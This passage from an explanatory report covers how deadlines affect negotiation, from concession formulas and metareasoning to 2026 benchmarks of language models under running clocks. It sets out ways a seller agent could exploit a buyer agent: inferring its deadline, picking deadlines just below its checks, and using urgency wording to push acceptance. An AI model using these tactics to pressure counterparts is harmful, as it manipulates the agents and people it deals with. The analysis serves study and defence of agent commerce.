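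Time pressure can also make people reject offers. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2003), in *Bargaining Under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game*, found that responders rejected about 60% of offers under a tight time limit and about 20% without one. The difference disappeared as people played more rounds. A seller that saves a greedy offer for the last moment therefore risks losing the sale if the buyer is an inexperienced human, but a program that accepts any gain, however small, would take the offer.

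### How automated negotiators concede

Programmers gave software negotiators explicit rules for handling deadlines long before language models existed. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings developed a widely used set of these rules in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). They did this while building agents for a British Telecom project to negotiate over services such as designing a customer's network.

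In their *time-dependent tactics*, an agent moves from its opening offer to its reservation value as its deadline approaches. At time *t*, an agent with deadline *T* has covered a fraction

α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ)(*t*/*T*)^(1/β)

of the range between the best price it can hope for and the worst it will accept. The constant κ sets the opening offer, and β sets the shape of the path. If β is below 1, the agent barely moves until time is almost up, which negotiation researchers call a *Boulware* tactic. If β is above 1, the agent is a *Conceder* and gives up most of the range early.

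Suppose the buyer of the machine part has 20 minutes, hopes to pay $50 and will pay at most $100. With κ = 0.1, it opens at $55.

| Minutes elapsed | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55.00 | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| 5 | $55.04 | $66.25 | $89.10 |
| 10 | $56.41 | $77.50 | $94.17 |
| 15 | $65.68 | $88.75 | $97.48 |
| 18 | $81.57 | $95.50 | $99.06 |
| 20 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

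The agent accepts any offer better than the counter-offer it is about to make. It may therefore accept terms it refused ten minutes earlier, simply because time has passed.

A seller can work out the deadline from the path of the buyer's offers. If the buyer concedes steadily, its offers rise by $2.25 a minute. A seller that knows what the part is worth to the buyer can calculate that the offers will reach $100 after 45/2.25 = 20 minutes. The Boulware path takes only slightly more work. Between minutes 10 and 15, the increase over the opening offer grows from $1.41 to $10.68, a factor of about 7.6. Since (15/10)⁵ is also about 7.6, the seller can infer that 1/β is 5 and again find a deadline of 20 minutes.

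The seller now asks for $99 and refuses to move. If its own deadline is later than 20 minutes, it only has to wait. The steady buyer accepts in the last half-minute, because its next offer would be above $99. The Boulware buyer also accepts, but later. Holding out hides its intentions for longer, but its formula still raises its offer to $100 at the deadline.

This calculation requires the seller to know the buyer's reservation value. A buyer that would stop at $100 after 20 minutes and one that would stop at $145 after 40 minutes both raise their offers by $2.25 a minute, so the seller can't tell from the offers alone which deadline is real. A buyer that keeps its reservation value secret therefore also hides its deadline, though secrecy is hard when the goods have a well-known value. But a seller that can wait doesn't need to know the exact deadline, since the buyer's offers will keep rising.

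Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, studied agents that use time-dependent tactics and have only partial information about each other. The agent with the later deadline gets the whole surplus, as in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, but here delay itself also affects the agents' payoffs.

In one of their simulations, a buyer benefited from delay and knew that the seller's deadline was one of two times, both before the buyer's own deadline. The buyer could raise its offer to the seller's lowest acceptable price by the first time, or wait until the second and risk losing the deal. Waiting was better on average only if the probability of the earlier deadline was about 0.3 or less. Uncertainty could make the buyer raise its offer sooner, but the seller still got only its lowest acceptable price.

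Time-dependent tactics are vulnerable because the agent keeps conceding even if the other side gives nothing in return. Faratin and colleagues' system also includes *imitative tactics*, which copy the other side's recent concessions. An agent that used only these would hold its current offer if the seller refused to move. It would lose some deals with stubborn sellers, but a seller could no longer get a better price just by waiting. The system lets an agent combine the two kinds of tactic and change their weights over time, so it could still concede more readily near a real deadline.

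Another tactic sets the agent's deadline according to its alternatives. The agent allows itself more time when it is negotiating with more sellers, and less as its negotiations grow longer. If the number of sellers doubles and the average length of the conversations stays the same, it has twice as long. However, its principal may need the part by a fixed time, which the tactic cannot extend.

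## How long to think when thinking takes time

In the bargaining models above, both sides know how much money they are dividing. But a buyer's agent often has to work out what a deal is worth before a deadline, so it must also decide when to stop thinking and answer.

### The value of computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard rule for this decision in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated thinking as an action with costs and benefits of its own. Suppose action *a* looks best now, and *a*′ is the action that will look best after a computation *S*, which takes *t* seconds. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, gives the value of the computation in a form that simplifies to

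V(*S*) = [U(*a*′) − U(*a*)] − C(*t*).

Here U measures how good an action's outcome is, and C(*t*) is the loss from spending time *t*. The agent can't know a computation's result beforehand, so it averages over the possible results. It keeps choosing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then it acts.

In the machine-part example, 70% of parts are good, and the buyer can gain $20 from a good part or lose $40 on a bad one. Suppose delay now costs the buyer 5 cents a second, perhaps because its machine is standing idle. Without a check, its best action is to accept, which gains $2 on average. The 60-second check changes that action only when the part is bad, and refusing then saves $40. The average benefit is therefore 0.3 × $40 = $12, and the delay costs 60 × $0.05 = $3, so the value of the computation is $9. A buyer that checks gains $11 on average after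 the cost of delay.

A computation that cannot change the decision has no benefit. If the part cost $35, the buyer would want even a bad one, so it would have no reason to check and a short deadline would not harm it. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell (2013) applied the same idea to a program that plays Othello. The program skipped any position that could not change which move looked best. Against a standard program that searched six moves ahead, it won six games out of eight while examining about a sixtieth as many positions.

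A computation is harder to value when it is useful only because of the computations that follow it. The buyer may have to look up its machine's model number before it can compare the part with the machine. The number alone won't change the decision, so an agent that valued this lookup by itself would skip it and accept the part unchecked. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) found that agents that look only one step ahead tend to stop too early for this reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the full definition of a computation's value counts the improvement from continuing in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations.

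Hay and colleagues also proved that the average number of computations a rational agent performs cannot exceed the value of knowing everything relevant, divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect knowledge of the part is worth $12, so at 5 cents a second the buyer should think for at most 240 seconds on average, whatever checks are available. The buyer may think for longer in a particular case because the evidence can keep balancing out, so even a generous deadline will sometimes interrupt useful work.

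### Which deadlines hurt

Suppose the buyer can also run a shorter check that takes 20 seconds and catches half of the bad parts. The buyer would then buy every good part and half of the bad ones, so it expects 0.7 × 20 − 0.15 × 40 = $8, or $7 after paying $1 for the delay. This is more than it expects with no check but less than with the full one, so it uses the short check only when it has less than a minute.

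The table gives the average gains, with the buyer's figures after delay costs. Waiting costs the seller nothing.

| Offer stays open for | Buyer's best plan | Buyer, if 70% are good | Seller, if 70% are good | Buyer, if 60% are good | Seller, if 60% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds or more | Full check | $11 | $21.00 | $9 | $18 |
| 20 to 59 seconds | Short check | $7 | $25.50 | $3 | $24 |
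| Under 20 seconds | No check: accept at 70%, refuse at 60% | $2 | $30.00 | $0 | $0 |

A deadline hurts the buyer only when it rules out a check the buyer would have used. Cutting the time from ten minutes to one makes no difference, but cutting it from 60 seconds to 59 costs the buyer $4. Cutting it further to 20 seconds costs nothing more, but cutting it to 19 costs another $5.

A seller that knows these times would therefore set a 19-second deadline when 70% of parts are good. A one-second deadline would earn it no more and might expire before the buyer's agent could accept. When only 60% of parts are good, a rational buyer with no time to check refuses, so the seller does best with a deadline just under 60 seconds. That leaves time for the short check, which catches only half of the bad parts, but that is enough to make buying a part that passes worthwhile.

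How long the buyer should check also depends on the cost of delay. The short check takes 20 seconds and gains the buyer $6, or 30 cents a second. The full check takes 40 seconds longer and gains another $6, or 15 cents a second. If delay cost between 15 and 30 cents a second, the buyer would choose the short check even with unlimited time. Above 30 cents, it would accept immediately, so no deadline could hurt it.

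A seller can learn how long a buyer's agent takes to run its checks by timing its replies, or by varying the deadline and counting refusals. An agent with time for the short check refuses 15% of parts, so it has about a 4% chance of accepting 20 in a row. If the agent accepts 20 in a row, the seller can be fairly confident that the deadline is too short for any check.

### Checks that can stop early

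These sharp steps exist because each check gives no information until it ends. Computer scientists have studied methods without this weakness since the 1980s. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) called them *anytime algorithms*. An agent can interrupt one at any point and get an answer, but how useful the answer is depends on how long the algorithm has run. For example, a program that plans delivery routes might start with any route that reaches every customer and then keep looking for shorter ones. A *performance profile* describes how the quality of the answer improves with running time.

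Suppose the buyer's full check were an anytime algorithm that produced the short check's result after 20 seconds. The buyer would reject the bad parts found by then, which make up 15% of all parts, and spend another 40 seconds on each of the others. It would still catch every bad part, but would take an average of 54 seconds per part instead of 60, and would expect $11.30 instead of $11.

If the buyer used an anytime check, which finds bad parts at a steady rate throughout the minute, a deadline one second shorter would no longer wipe out the check's whole benefit. Each second removed would cost the buyer 15 cents, which is 20 cents of lost protection minus 5 cents saved on delay. The seller would gain the same 15 cents, so it would still want the shortest deadline the buyer could meet, and very short deadlines would remain just as harmful.

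*Contract algorithms* need to know in advance how long they have, and may produce nothing if interrupted. A language model told to reason at a fixed level of effort and then answer behaves somewhat like one. If the seller may demand an answer at any moment, an agent can run a contract algorithm repeatedly, starting with one second and doubling the time at each attempt, and keep the last completed answer.

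Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, analysed how much an agent loses by not knowing its deadline. The worst time to interrupt it is just before a run finishes, because it gets no result from the time spent on that run. With doubling, the runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. An agent interrupted just before the 31st second has only the answer from its eight-second run, although it could have used almost all 31 seconds for a single run if it had known the deadline. An agent with one processor may therefore need to be up to four times as fast to make up for not knowing, and no other schedule has a better worst case.

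More computing power reduces this loss. Bernstein and colleagues' formula gives a factor of about 2.6 for two processors running in parallel, 2.1 for three and 1.4 for ten. An agent that can run several checks at once is therefore harder to hurt with a surprise demand. This is one way unequal computing power can matter even between agents that use the same model.

An interim answer helps only if the agent can still act on it, so when an offer can disappear without warning, the buyer has to accept before it does. Suppose the offer will last either 30 or 90 seconds and the buyer can run only one of its two original checks. The short check earns $7 in either case. The full check earns $11 if the offer lasts 90 seconds, but the buyer loses $1.50 to delay if it lapses first. The full check is better only if the buyer is more than 68% sure that the offer will last 90 seconds. A seller can therefore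 get the buyer to run the shorter check just by making it unsure how long the offer will last.

### Several offers that expire together

An agent with several expiring offers also has to decide how much time to give each. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, by Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, describes a planner with two unfinished plans that each need five more minutes and expire in six. The planner should finish one and drop the other, because dividing its time equally would complete neither.

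The same applies to two machine parts that each need a 60-second check and whose offers both lapse in 70 seconds. Before subtracting the cost of delay, a buyer that checks one part and accepts the other unchecked expects $14 + $2 = $16. If it splits the time evenly, with 35 seconds for each part, it finishes neither check and expects only $4.

With more offers, finding the best schedule becomes difficult. If the agent knows every deadline, at least one best schedule takes offers one at a time in the order they expire, but the agent must still decide which to ignore. Shperberg and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It becomes easier when each extra minute spent on an option adds less benefit than the minute before. They point out that the agent has little time for planning its schedule, so they looked for quick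 approximations. A seller that sends many offers at once can therefore make the buyer use up some of its time on planning before it has checked any of them.

### Thinking as a move in the game

So far, the buyer has chosen its checks by weighing only what it gains and loses from them. When both agents have to compute, the best use of one agent's time can depend on what the other does. *Bargaining with limited computation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) treats each agent's choice of what to compute as part of its negotiating strategy.

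An earlier version, *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000), describes two delivery companies that could save mileage by sharing their vans and customers. Finding the best routes exactly is too hard, so each company has an anytime algorithm and a deadline. At every step, it can work on its own routes, the other company's routes or a joint plan. At the deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide the value of its joint plan. If the other refuses, each uses the routes it has found for itself, so a company's outside option depends on how well it has used its time.

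In a *deliberation equilibrium*, neither agent can gain by changing what it computes or how it bargains, as long as the other keeps to its own strategy. A company that knows it will receive the offer does best to work only on its own routes and accept any offer worth at least as much as those routes. Better routes raise the minimum it will accept, and computing anything else would not help it.

The company that makes the offer has a harder choice. If both sides can predict exactly how their algorithms will improve, it should spend all its time either on the joint plan or on its own routes. It chooses the joint plan if that plan's value, minus what the other company must receive, exceeds the value of its own routes. If progress is uncertain, it may switch between problems several times and even work on the other company's routes.

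Working out the other company's routes before making an offer can be worthwhile. Suppose the joint plan is worth $100 a day, the proposer's own routes are worth $30, and the other company's routes are worth $20 or $60 with equal probability. If the proposer doesn't know which, its best offer is $20. Half the time the other company accepts and the proposer keeps $80, and otherwise the proposer gets $30, for an average of $55. If it works out the other company's routes first, it can offer exactly what they are worth and average $60. Spending time on this is worthwhile as long as it makes the joint plan less than $5 a day worse.

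The receiver gains nothing from the proposer's research. When the receiver's routes are worth $60, it gets $60 whether it accepts the better offer or refuses the poor one. The research prevents failed deals, but the proposer takes all of that gain.

A bidder in an auction may also study its rivals to avoid wasted work. Suppose it costs a bidder $10 to work out what an item is worth to it and $1 to find out whether a rival will outbid it anyway, and there is a 60% chance that the rival will. Studying the item first always costs $10, while studying the rival first costs $5 on average, because the bidder spends $1 and then needs to spend the other $10 only 40% of the time.

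Larson and Sandholm's *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* showed that a bidder may use computation to study its rivals' values even in an ordinary auction with rising bids. The bidding would reveal those values anyway, but the bidder may prefer to learn early that it should leave. In the paper's model, this can happen when each step of computation costs money, both in these auctions and in sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. It doesn't happen in either type when computation is free but has to stop at a deadline. Findings about agents that pay for every step may therefore not hold for agents that mainly lack time.

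Larson and Sandholm call it *strong strategic computation* when an agent spends computation on another agent's problem, and *weak strategic computation* when it only uses what it knows about the other agent's performance profile. The seller that sets a 19-second deadline because the buyer's shortest check takes 20 seconds is doing the weak kind. It would be doing the strong kind if it ran its own copy of the buyer's model to see how the model would evaluate the offer. The strong kind should be easier against software than against people, because many agents run on the same commercial models and a seller can buy access to them.

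Unlike the delivery companies, a seller that makes an exploding offer chooses the deadline. The buyer responds with the best plan that fits the deadline, so the seller's best deadlines for the machine part and the buyer's responses to them also form an equilibrium. The buyer responds rationally but still gets less than it would from an open offer.

In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, a later paper by the same researchers, agents compute while they exchange offers. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* had anticipated that offers and refusals would then reveal something about what each side had computed so far. A refusal, and the time it took, could show a counterpart how much checking the agent had done.

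### Where these models fit language models badly

All these calculations depend on reliable performance profiles. Larson and Sandholm build theirs from records of earlier runs, and in the uncertain cases they assume that both sides have the same profiles and know it. Earlier runs are a less reliable guide for an agent built on a language model. Its reasoning may vary in length from one run to the next, its provider may update the model, the provider's servers may be busy, and its lookups depend on other companies' systems. A check that is equally likely to take 15 or 25 seconds averages 20 seconds, but it will miss a 20-second deadline half the time.

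The counterpart can also send messages that lengthen the model's reasoning. Timings from ordinary purchases may therefore underestimate how long the model will take when a counterpart is trying to exploit its slowness.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that an answer never gets worse with more time. A route planner can guarantee this by keeping the best route it has found, because it can measure the length of every route. A language model judging whether a part will fit has no such measure, and more reasoning can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The model may also lose track of time, as in the hiring negotiations described earlier. The software around the model can at least track the time and decide when to stop.

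An agent must also judge how good its own checks are. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a study of decisions when computation uses resources, points out that the value of learning whether an algorithm works depends on how likely the agent already thinks it is to work. Confidence in a check matters in a similar way. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that its 20-second check catches every bad part. It expects $13 from the short check and $11 from the full one, so it stops after 20 seconds even when the offer stays open. It actually earns $7, which is $4 less than it would have earned with the full check and the same loss a 59-second deadline would have caused.

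The remaining assumption is that the agent starts with the right probabilities. The buyer believes 70% of parts are good, but that may be true of offers overall and not of hurried ones. Suppose sellers can tell whether a part will fit, and that those with good parts hurry the buyer half the time while those with bad parts always do. Out of 100 offers, 35 good parts and 30 bad ones then come with a short deadline, so only 54% of the hurried parts are good. Accepting one unchecked loses the buyer almost $8 on average. A buyer that kept using the 70% figure would expect to gain $2 and accept every time.

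## How language models perform against a running clock

The calculations in the previous section assume that an agent has accurate estimates of how long its checks take and stops when the value of further computation falls below zero. Most tests of language models can't show whether models do this, because nothing in the test changes until the model answers. In some newer tests, the environment keeps changing while the model reasons, and even the strongest models do much worse.

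A model can fail a timed test by answering too late, or by answering in time but badly. A seller who makes an exploding offer wants the model to accept hastily, and loses the sale if it answers late. Most of the evidence so far is about late answers.

### Realtime-Bench

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 12 AI models on 50 tasks that they can fail by responding too slowly. Thirty take place on imitation websites and 20 are games. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction before the bidding closes, without spending more than $3,600. In another, it has to book cinema seats while the available seats keep changing. The agent can see a new screenshot every second, but it misses any that appear while it is working on an earlier one.

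The researchers used three clocks. With the *wall clock*, the task continues for as long as the model really takes, including any delay on its provider's servers. The *paused clock* stops the task while the model works. The *token clock* moves the task forward according to how much the model writes, however fast its servers are. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the delay in seconds is

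Δ*t* = *n* / (*Bf*),

where *n* is the number of tokens the model writes before it acts, *f* is the number of screenshots per second, and *B* is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots. In the main experiments, *B* was 64 and *f* was 1, so a model that wrote 640 tokens acted ten seconds late.

On the wall clock, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result in any run, at 44%. At its higher reasoning effort, it succeeded in all three attempts on 36% of the tasks. The 36% figure is more relevant to an agent that gets only one chance at an offer.

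The results with the clock paused show that many of the failures were not due to a lack of ability. The table gives the percentage of tasks two of the models completed on each clock.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
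| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 70% | 34% | 24% |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock paused while it worked out each response, but only 14% when the clock kept running. Slow servers explain only part of this drop, because Claude completed only 30% when the clock counted tokens instead of seconds, which removes the effect of server speed. There were only 50 tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points and small differences in the table mean little.

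### When more reasoning makes things worse

All six models tested on the paused clock did better at high effort than at low. On the token clock, high effort hurt Claude Opus 5 but helped Kimi K3, which rose from 24% to 36%. On the wall clock, six of the nine models tested at both settings completed fewer tasks at high effort, averaged over three runs, and the other three gained less than 1.5 percentage points.

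Answering quickly was not enough to succeed either. OpenAI Decisions, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text, took 1.1 seconds per decision but completed only about 9% of its tasks. GPT-6 Astra did far better, though it took three to four seconds per decision.

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that delay can halve a model's score even when its judgement is almost perfect. Models followed simulated streams of events, such as a support call in which the recorder has to pause while the customer reads out card details. Each decision stayed in force until the next one arrived, and the score was the share of time during which the decision in force was right. GPT-6 Astra at low effort chose correctly 99.9% of the time when time didn't count, but scored only 49.5% when it did, because most of its decisions took effect about two seconds late and the right decision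 had often changed by then. Jev, a commercial model built for fast decisions, was right only 62.4% of the time without a clock, but it answered in about a quarter of a second and scored 58.5% with one.

The cost of lateness follows a simple formula. If the right decision changes *K* times in *H* seconds, and the model always answers correctly but *L* seconds late, it is right for

1 − *KL*/*H*

of the time, as long as *L* is shorter than the gap between changes. The same arithmetic would apply to a buyer facing a seller that keeps revising its terms. If the buyer takes four seconds to respond and the terms change every ten, its latest answer fits the current terms 60% of the time. If they change every five seconds, that falls to 20%.

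Lin and Wang also turned off reasoning in two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 52.1% to 55.5%, because it became faster and its judgement remained fairly good. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 45.5% to 30.9%, because without reasoning it was wrong more than half the time. An owner who lowers an agent's reasoning effort to meet short deadlines therefore needs to know how well that model judges with less reasoning.

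### What goes wrong

To find out why models failed against the wall clock, Tang and colleagues had an AI judge read each failed attempt and pick one main cause. Of the 2,326 failures it could classify, 41% were failures of timing: the model reasoned for too long (19%), acted or waited at the wrong time (13%), or missed a change on the screen (9%). Another 21% were tasks that the model never finished, and 16% were mistakes in operating the website or game. Slow servers held up some of the unfinished tasks, so time probably played a part in more than 41% of failures.

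In a board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds and lost. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped sales for two cancelled boat cruises as required, but an order update then reopened sales for one of them. The model received the new screen, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise on sale.

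The three fast models, which had no adjustable effort setting, almost never reasoned for too long, but misjudging whether to act caused 26% of their failures, compared with about 10% to 13% for the other models. In a market, an agent with this weakness might accept an offer when it shouldn't, though the benchmark did not test that.

The researchers also gave the tasks to 27 people. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 32% for the best agent. On the websites, people succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The participants may have needed longer to absorb unfamiliar rules, even though they could read the instructions before starting. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a seller can give software deadlines that would be too short to use on people.

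### Reasoning and acting at the same time

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents in three simple games that advanced whether or not the agent was ready. The agents had to cross a road through traffic, steer a snake towards food that soon disappeared, and cook with a partner that did not wait for them. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

A *planning agent*, which could reason for as long as it liked, scored 0.92 when the game moved once every 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it moved every 4,000. At the faster pace, its plans were sensible but out of date. A *reactive agent*, which had to answer before each move, kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A planning agent would tend to miss an exploding offer, while a reactive agent would tend to answer without understanding it. A seller that made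 its offers both quicker to expire and more complicated might therefore cause trouble for either.

Wen and colleagues then combined the two in a system called *AgileThinker*. One model reasons continuously about the longer term. Just before each move, a second, faster model reads the unfinished reasoning and the current state of the game, then chooses an action. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as time got shorter, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder. It also did best when the researchers measured real time, with one move every six minutes, scoring 0.88 in the road-crossing game against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner.

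Cutting the slow model off when time ran out worked badly. In one comparison, a reasoning model that had to stop at a fixed limit scored 0.01, while a model that did not reason scored 0.39. Unlike the anytime algorithms described earlier, the interrupted model usually had no useful answer ready. AgileThinker avoids this problem by using a separate model to turn the partial reasoning into an answer. The main experiments used only DeepSeek's models, partly because AgileThinker requires access to the slow model's reasoning, which several large providers do not reveal.

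Lin and Wang found a similar benefit from pairing models. Their best system used a fast model for immediate answers and GPT-6 Astra to correct them. It scored 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for the fast model alone and 49.5% for Astra alone. They calculated the combined score from separate recordings, so running both models at once might be slower.

A late correction can also do harm. In one pairing, with events changing every second, letting the slow model overwrite the fast model's newer answers reduced the score from 56.7% to 49.4%. A buyer's agent built this way would need to check that the slow model's answer still applied to the current terms before acting on it.

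### Training a model to watch the clock

These systems divide the work between two models. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead tried to teach one small model when to think and when to act. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned more reward. The model played versions of the arcade games Snake and Frogger against a clock that counted tokens.

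The training had three parts. First, the model practised in games that kept moving while it reasoned. Second, new states of the game appeared in the middle of its reasoning, so it could revise its move before acting. Third, the games sped up as training went on. The model began with 1,600 tokens per move, and in the hardest version this allowance shrank by about a fifth every 40 training steps until it reached 50 tokens.

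The table shows how reward in Snake changed as the researchers added each part. The maximum reward is 1, and the column headings give the number of tokens between moves.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 | Familiar tasks, 100 | Familiar tasks, 50 | New task, 200 | New task, 100 | New task, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Games that keep moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
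| Plus new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Plus gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice against a running clock made the largest difference, especially at the highest speed. Seeing new states during reasoning helped most when the model had more time, probably because it could still act on them. Gradually increasing the speed helped a lot on familiar tasks but added little on the new task at the highest speed.

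In Frogger, a new task, a model trained in games that wait for each move lost every time at 50 tokens per move, because a car hit it while it was still thinking. A model trained to stop at a fixed token limit never ran out of time, but it made a bad move in 76% of games and won only 24%. The model with all three parts of the training won 69%, ran out of time in 19% and made a bad move in 12%. With 400 tokens per move, the fixed-limit model did slightly better than the one with all three parts, winning 97% of games against 95%.

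A fixed limit on reasoning therefore seems to work less well than judging how much time a situation allows. However, these results come from a single four-billion-parameter model playing simple games. The method also requires developers to control the speed of the environment during training. They could simulate a market at many speeds, but nobody has shown that a skill learned in a game about dodging cars would carry over to checking contracts.

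### Negotiating against the clock

The timed hiring negotiations described earlier are closer to commerce. In Sehgal and colleagues' main experiment, one agent played a hiring manager and the other a job candidate. They negotiated seven issues, including salary, holiday and location. Each agent had a private table of how many points each option was worth to it, and the two tables allowed trades that benefited both. Either could leave for an outside option worth 4,500 points.

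The agents had four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time the model took to write it plus the time a person would take to say it at 150 words a minute. The agents knew this rate, but in the basic version they had no clock and had to estimate how much time had passed. In the other version, the remaining time appeared before each message from the other side.

As reported earlier, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4% of deals without the countdown and 32% with it. The gap was widest under the longest time limit, at 11% and 56%. With the countdown, the odds that an agent accepted an offer of the same value under the same time limit were more than six times as high. The offers were no more generous, and the agents used about the same number of words.

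When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of minutes, the same model closed between 98% and 100% of deals. The few failures occurred because one agent chose its outside option. The model could plan its concessions when it could count the remaining turns. With a limit in minutes, it also had to estimate the time and decide how much to write, so the two tests are not exactly equivalent.

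When negotiations failed, the last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two agents together, more than twice the 9,000 they could have got from both outside options.

Software agents can exchange text without speaking it, so Sehgal and colleagues checked whether the simulated speaking time explained these results by repeating the test without it and with shorter limits. At 30 seconds, the agents closed 1% of deals without a countdown and 84% with one. At 15 seconds almost every negotiation failed with or without the countdown, and from two minutes upwards almost every one succeeded. The countdown therefore mattered in a narrow range of limits, where the agents had just enough time to reach a deal.

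### Too much reasoning to negotiate

Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with reasoning on or off, was the clearest case of reasoning leaving too little time to act. When no countdown was shown, its agents closed 31.3% of deals with reasoning off and none with it on. With reasoning on, they used about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message, and the average negotiation ended after 1.9 messages. Those messages contained about 94 words, or less than 40 seconds of speech, so reasoning probably used up most of the remaining time. Showing the countdown raised the success rate only to 3%.

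GPT-5 had a similar problem. It wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message, sent two or three messages per negotiation and closed 1% of deals without a countdown. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, closed the most deals of any model tested, 45% without a countdown and 72% with one. These models are all from 2025. Newer ones may write faster or pace their responses better, but Realtime-Bench found the same kind of failure in models released in 2026.

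The countdown improved results in most of the ten configurations, but the improvement was statistically significant in only five. Several models closed so few deals under any conditions that the test provided little evidence about their sense of time. In a second, harder scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest never closed more than 5% of deals, even with the countdown.

### "Act with urgency"

In another version, the researchers replaced the countdown with a short note before each message: "Deadline approaching--act with urgency." The note appeared from the first reply onwards and didn't show how much time was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this note than with an accurate countdown, and the difference was largest when the agents had six minutes.

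Telling the agent to hurry was therefore enough to make it more willing to agree, and it did not need to know the time. An opponent might get the same effect by writing the same words, whether or not a deadline existed. This is an inference, because the note in the experiment came from the negotiation software and was separate from the other agent's words. A model may give less weight to a request to hurry when it comes from someone trying to sell it something.

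Sehgal and colleagues tried two more ways of keeping the agents aware of time. In the first, they repeated the original limit before every message. In the second, they told each agent to estimate the elapsed time from the number of words exchanged, then work out how much was left. The table gives the percentage of deals closed.

| Model | What the researchers added | Without it | With it | With a countdown instead |
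|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeated limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Estimating the time worked better than a countdown for one model, less well for another and not at all for the third. Without the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of deals when the researchers left it alone, but between 21% and 60% when they told it to track the time. These conflicting results make it hard to attribute the failures to a single cause, such as forgetting the deadline or being unable to do the arithmetic. An owner also can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

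Agents can also misjudge how much time has passed between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of people and language models in 76 scenarios about when an assistant should look something up again and when it could rely on what it already knew. By default, the models behaved as if no time had passed. Even with timestamps, none scored above 65% on the paper's measure of agreement with people. Changing the prompt did little for most models, though further training showed more promise. In a purchase, an agent with this weakness might compare a new offer with a rival quote that had expired an hour ago, or waste time before a short deadline fetching a price it already had.

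### What the negotiation study leaves out

Sehgal and colleagues' experiment did not test an attack. Both agents ran on the same model with the same settings, so neither was faster or stronger. Neither was trying to exploit the other's slowness, and both faced the same time limit, so a missed deal hurt both.

The agents also had exact values for every term and nothing left to check, so when the countdown or the note made them accept sooner, the result was usually good for both sides. A buyer facing an exploding offer has to decide before it can get the information it needs. The same readiness to accept that rescued deals in the experiment could lead that buyer to take a bad part.

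### No direct test of expiring offers

No published experiment seems to have pitted an agent that makes expiring offers against a slower agent that needs time to check them, but several studies cover part of the question.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) comes closest to an exploding offer in its wording. In one case, a software salesperson offers a 20% discount that "expires tonight" and asks for at least a signed statement of intent. The agent's principal has already told it not to sign that night, not to shorten a 30-day security review and to let the discount lapse if necessary. The case tests whether the agent follows its instructions under pressure. It doesn't test whether the agent can judge an offer in time, because the deadline exists only in the salesperson's message and the principal has already made the decision.

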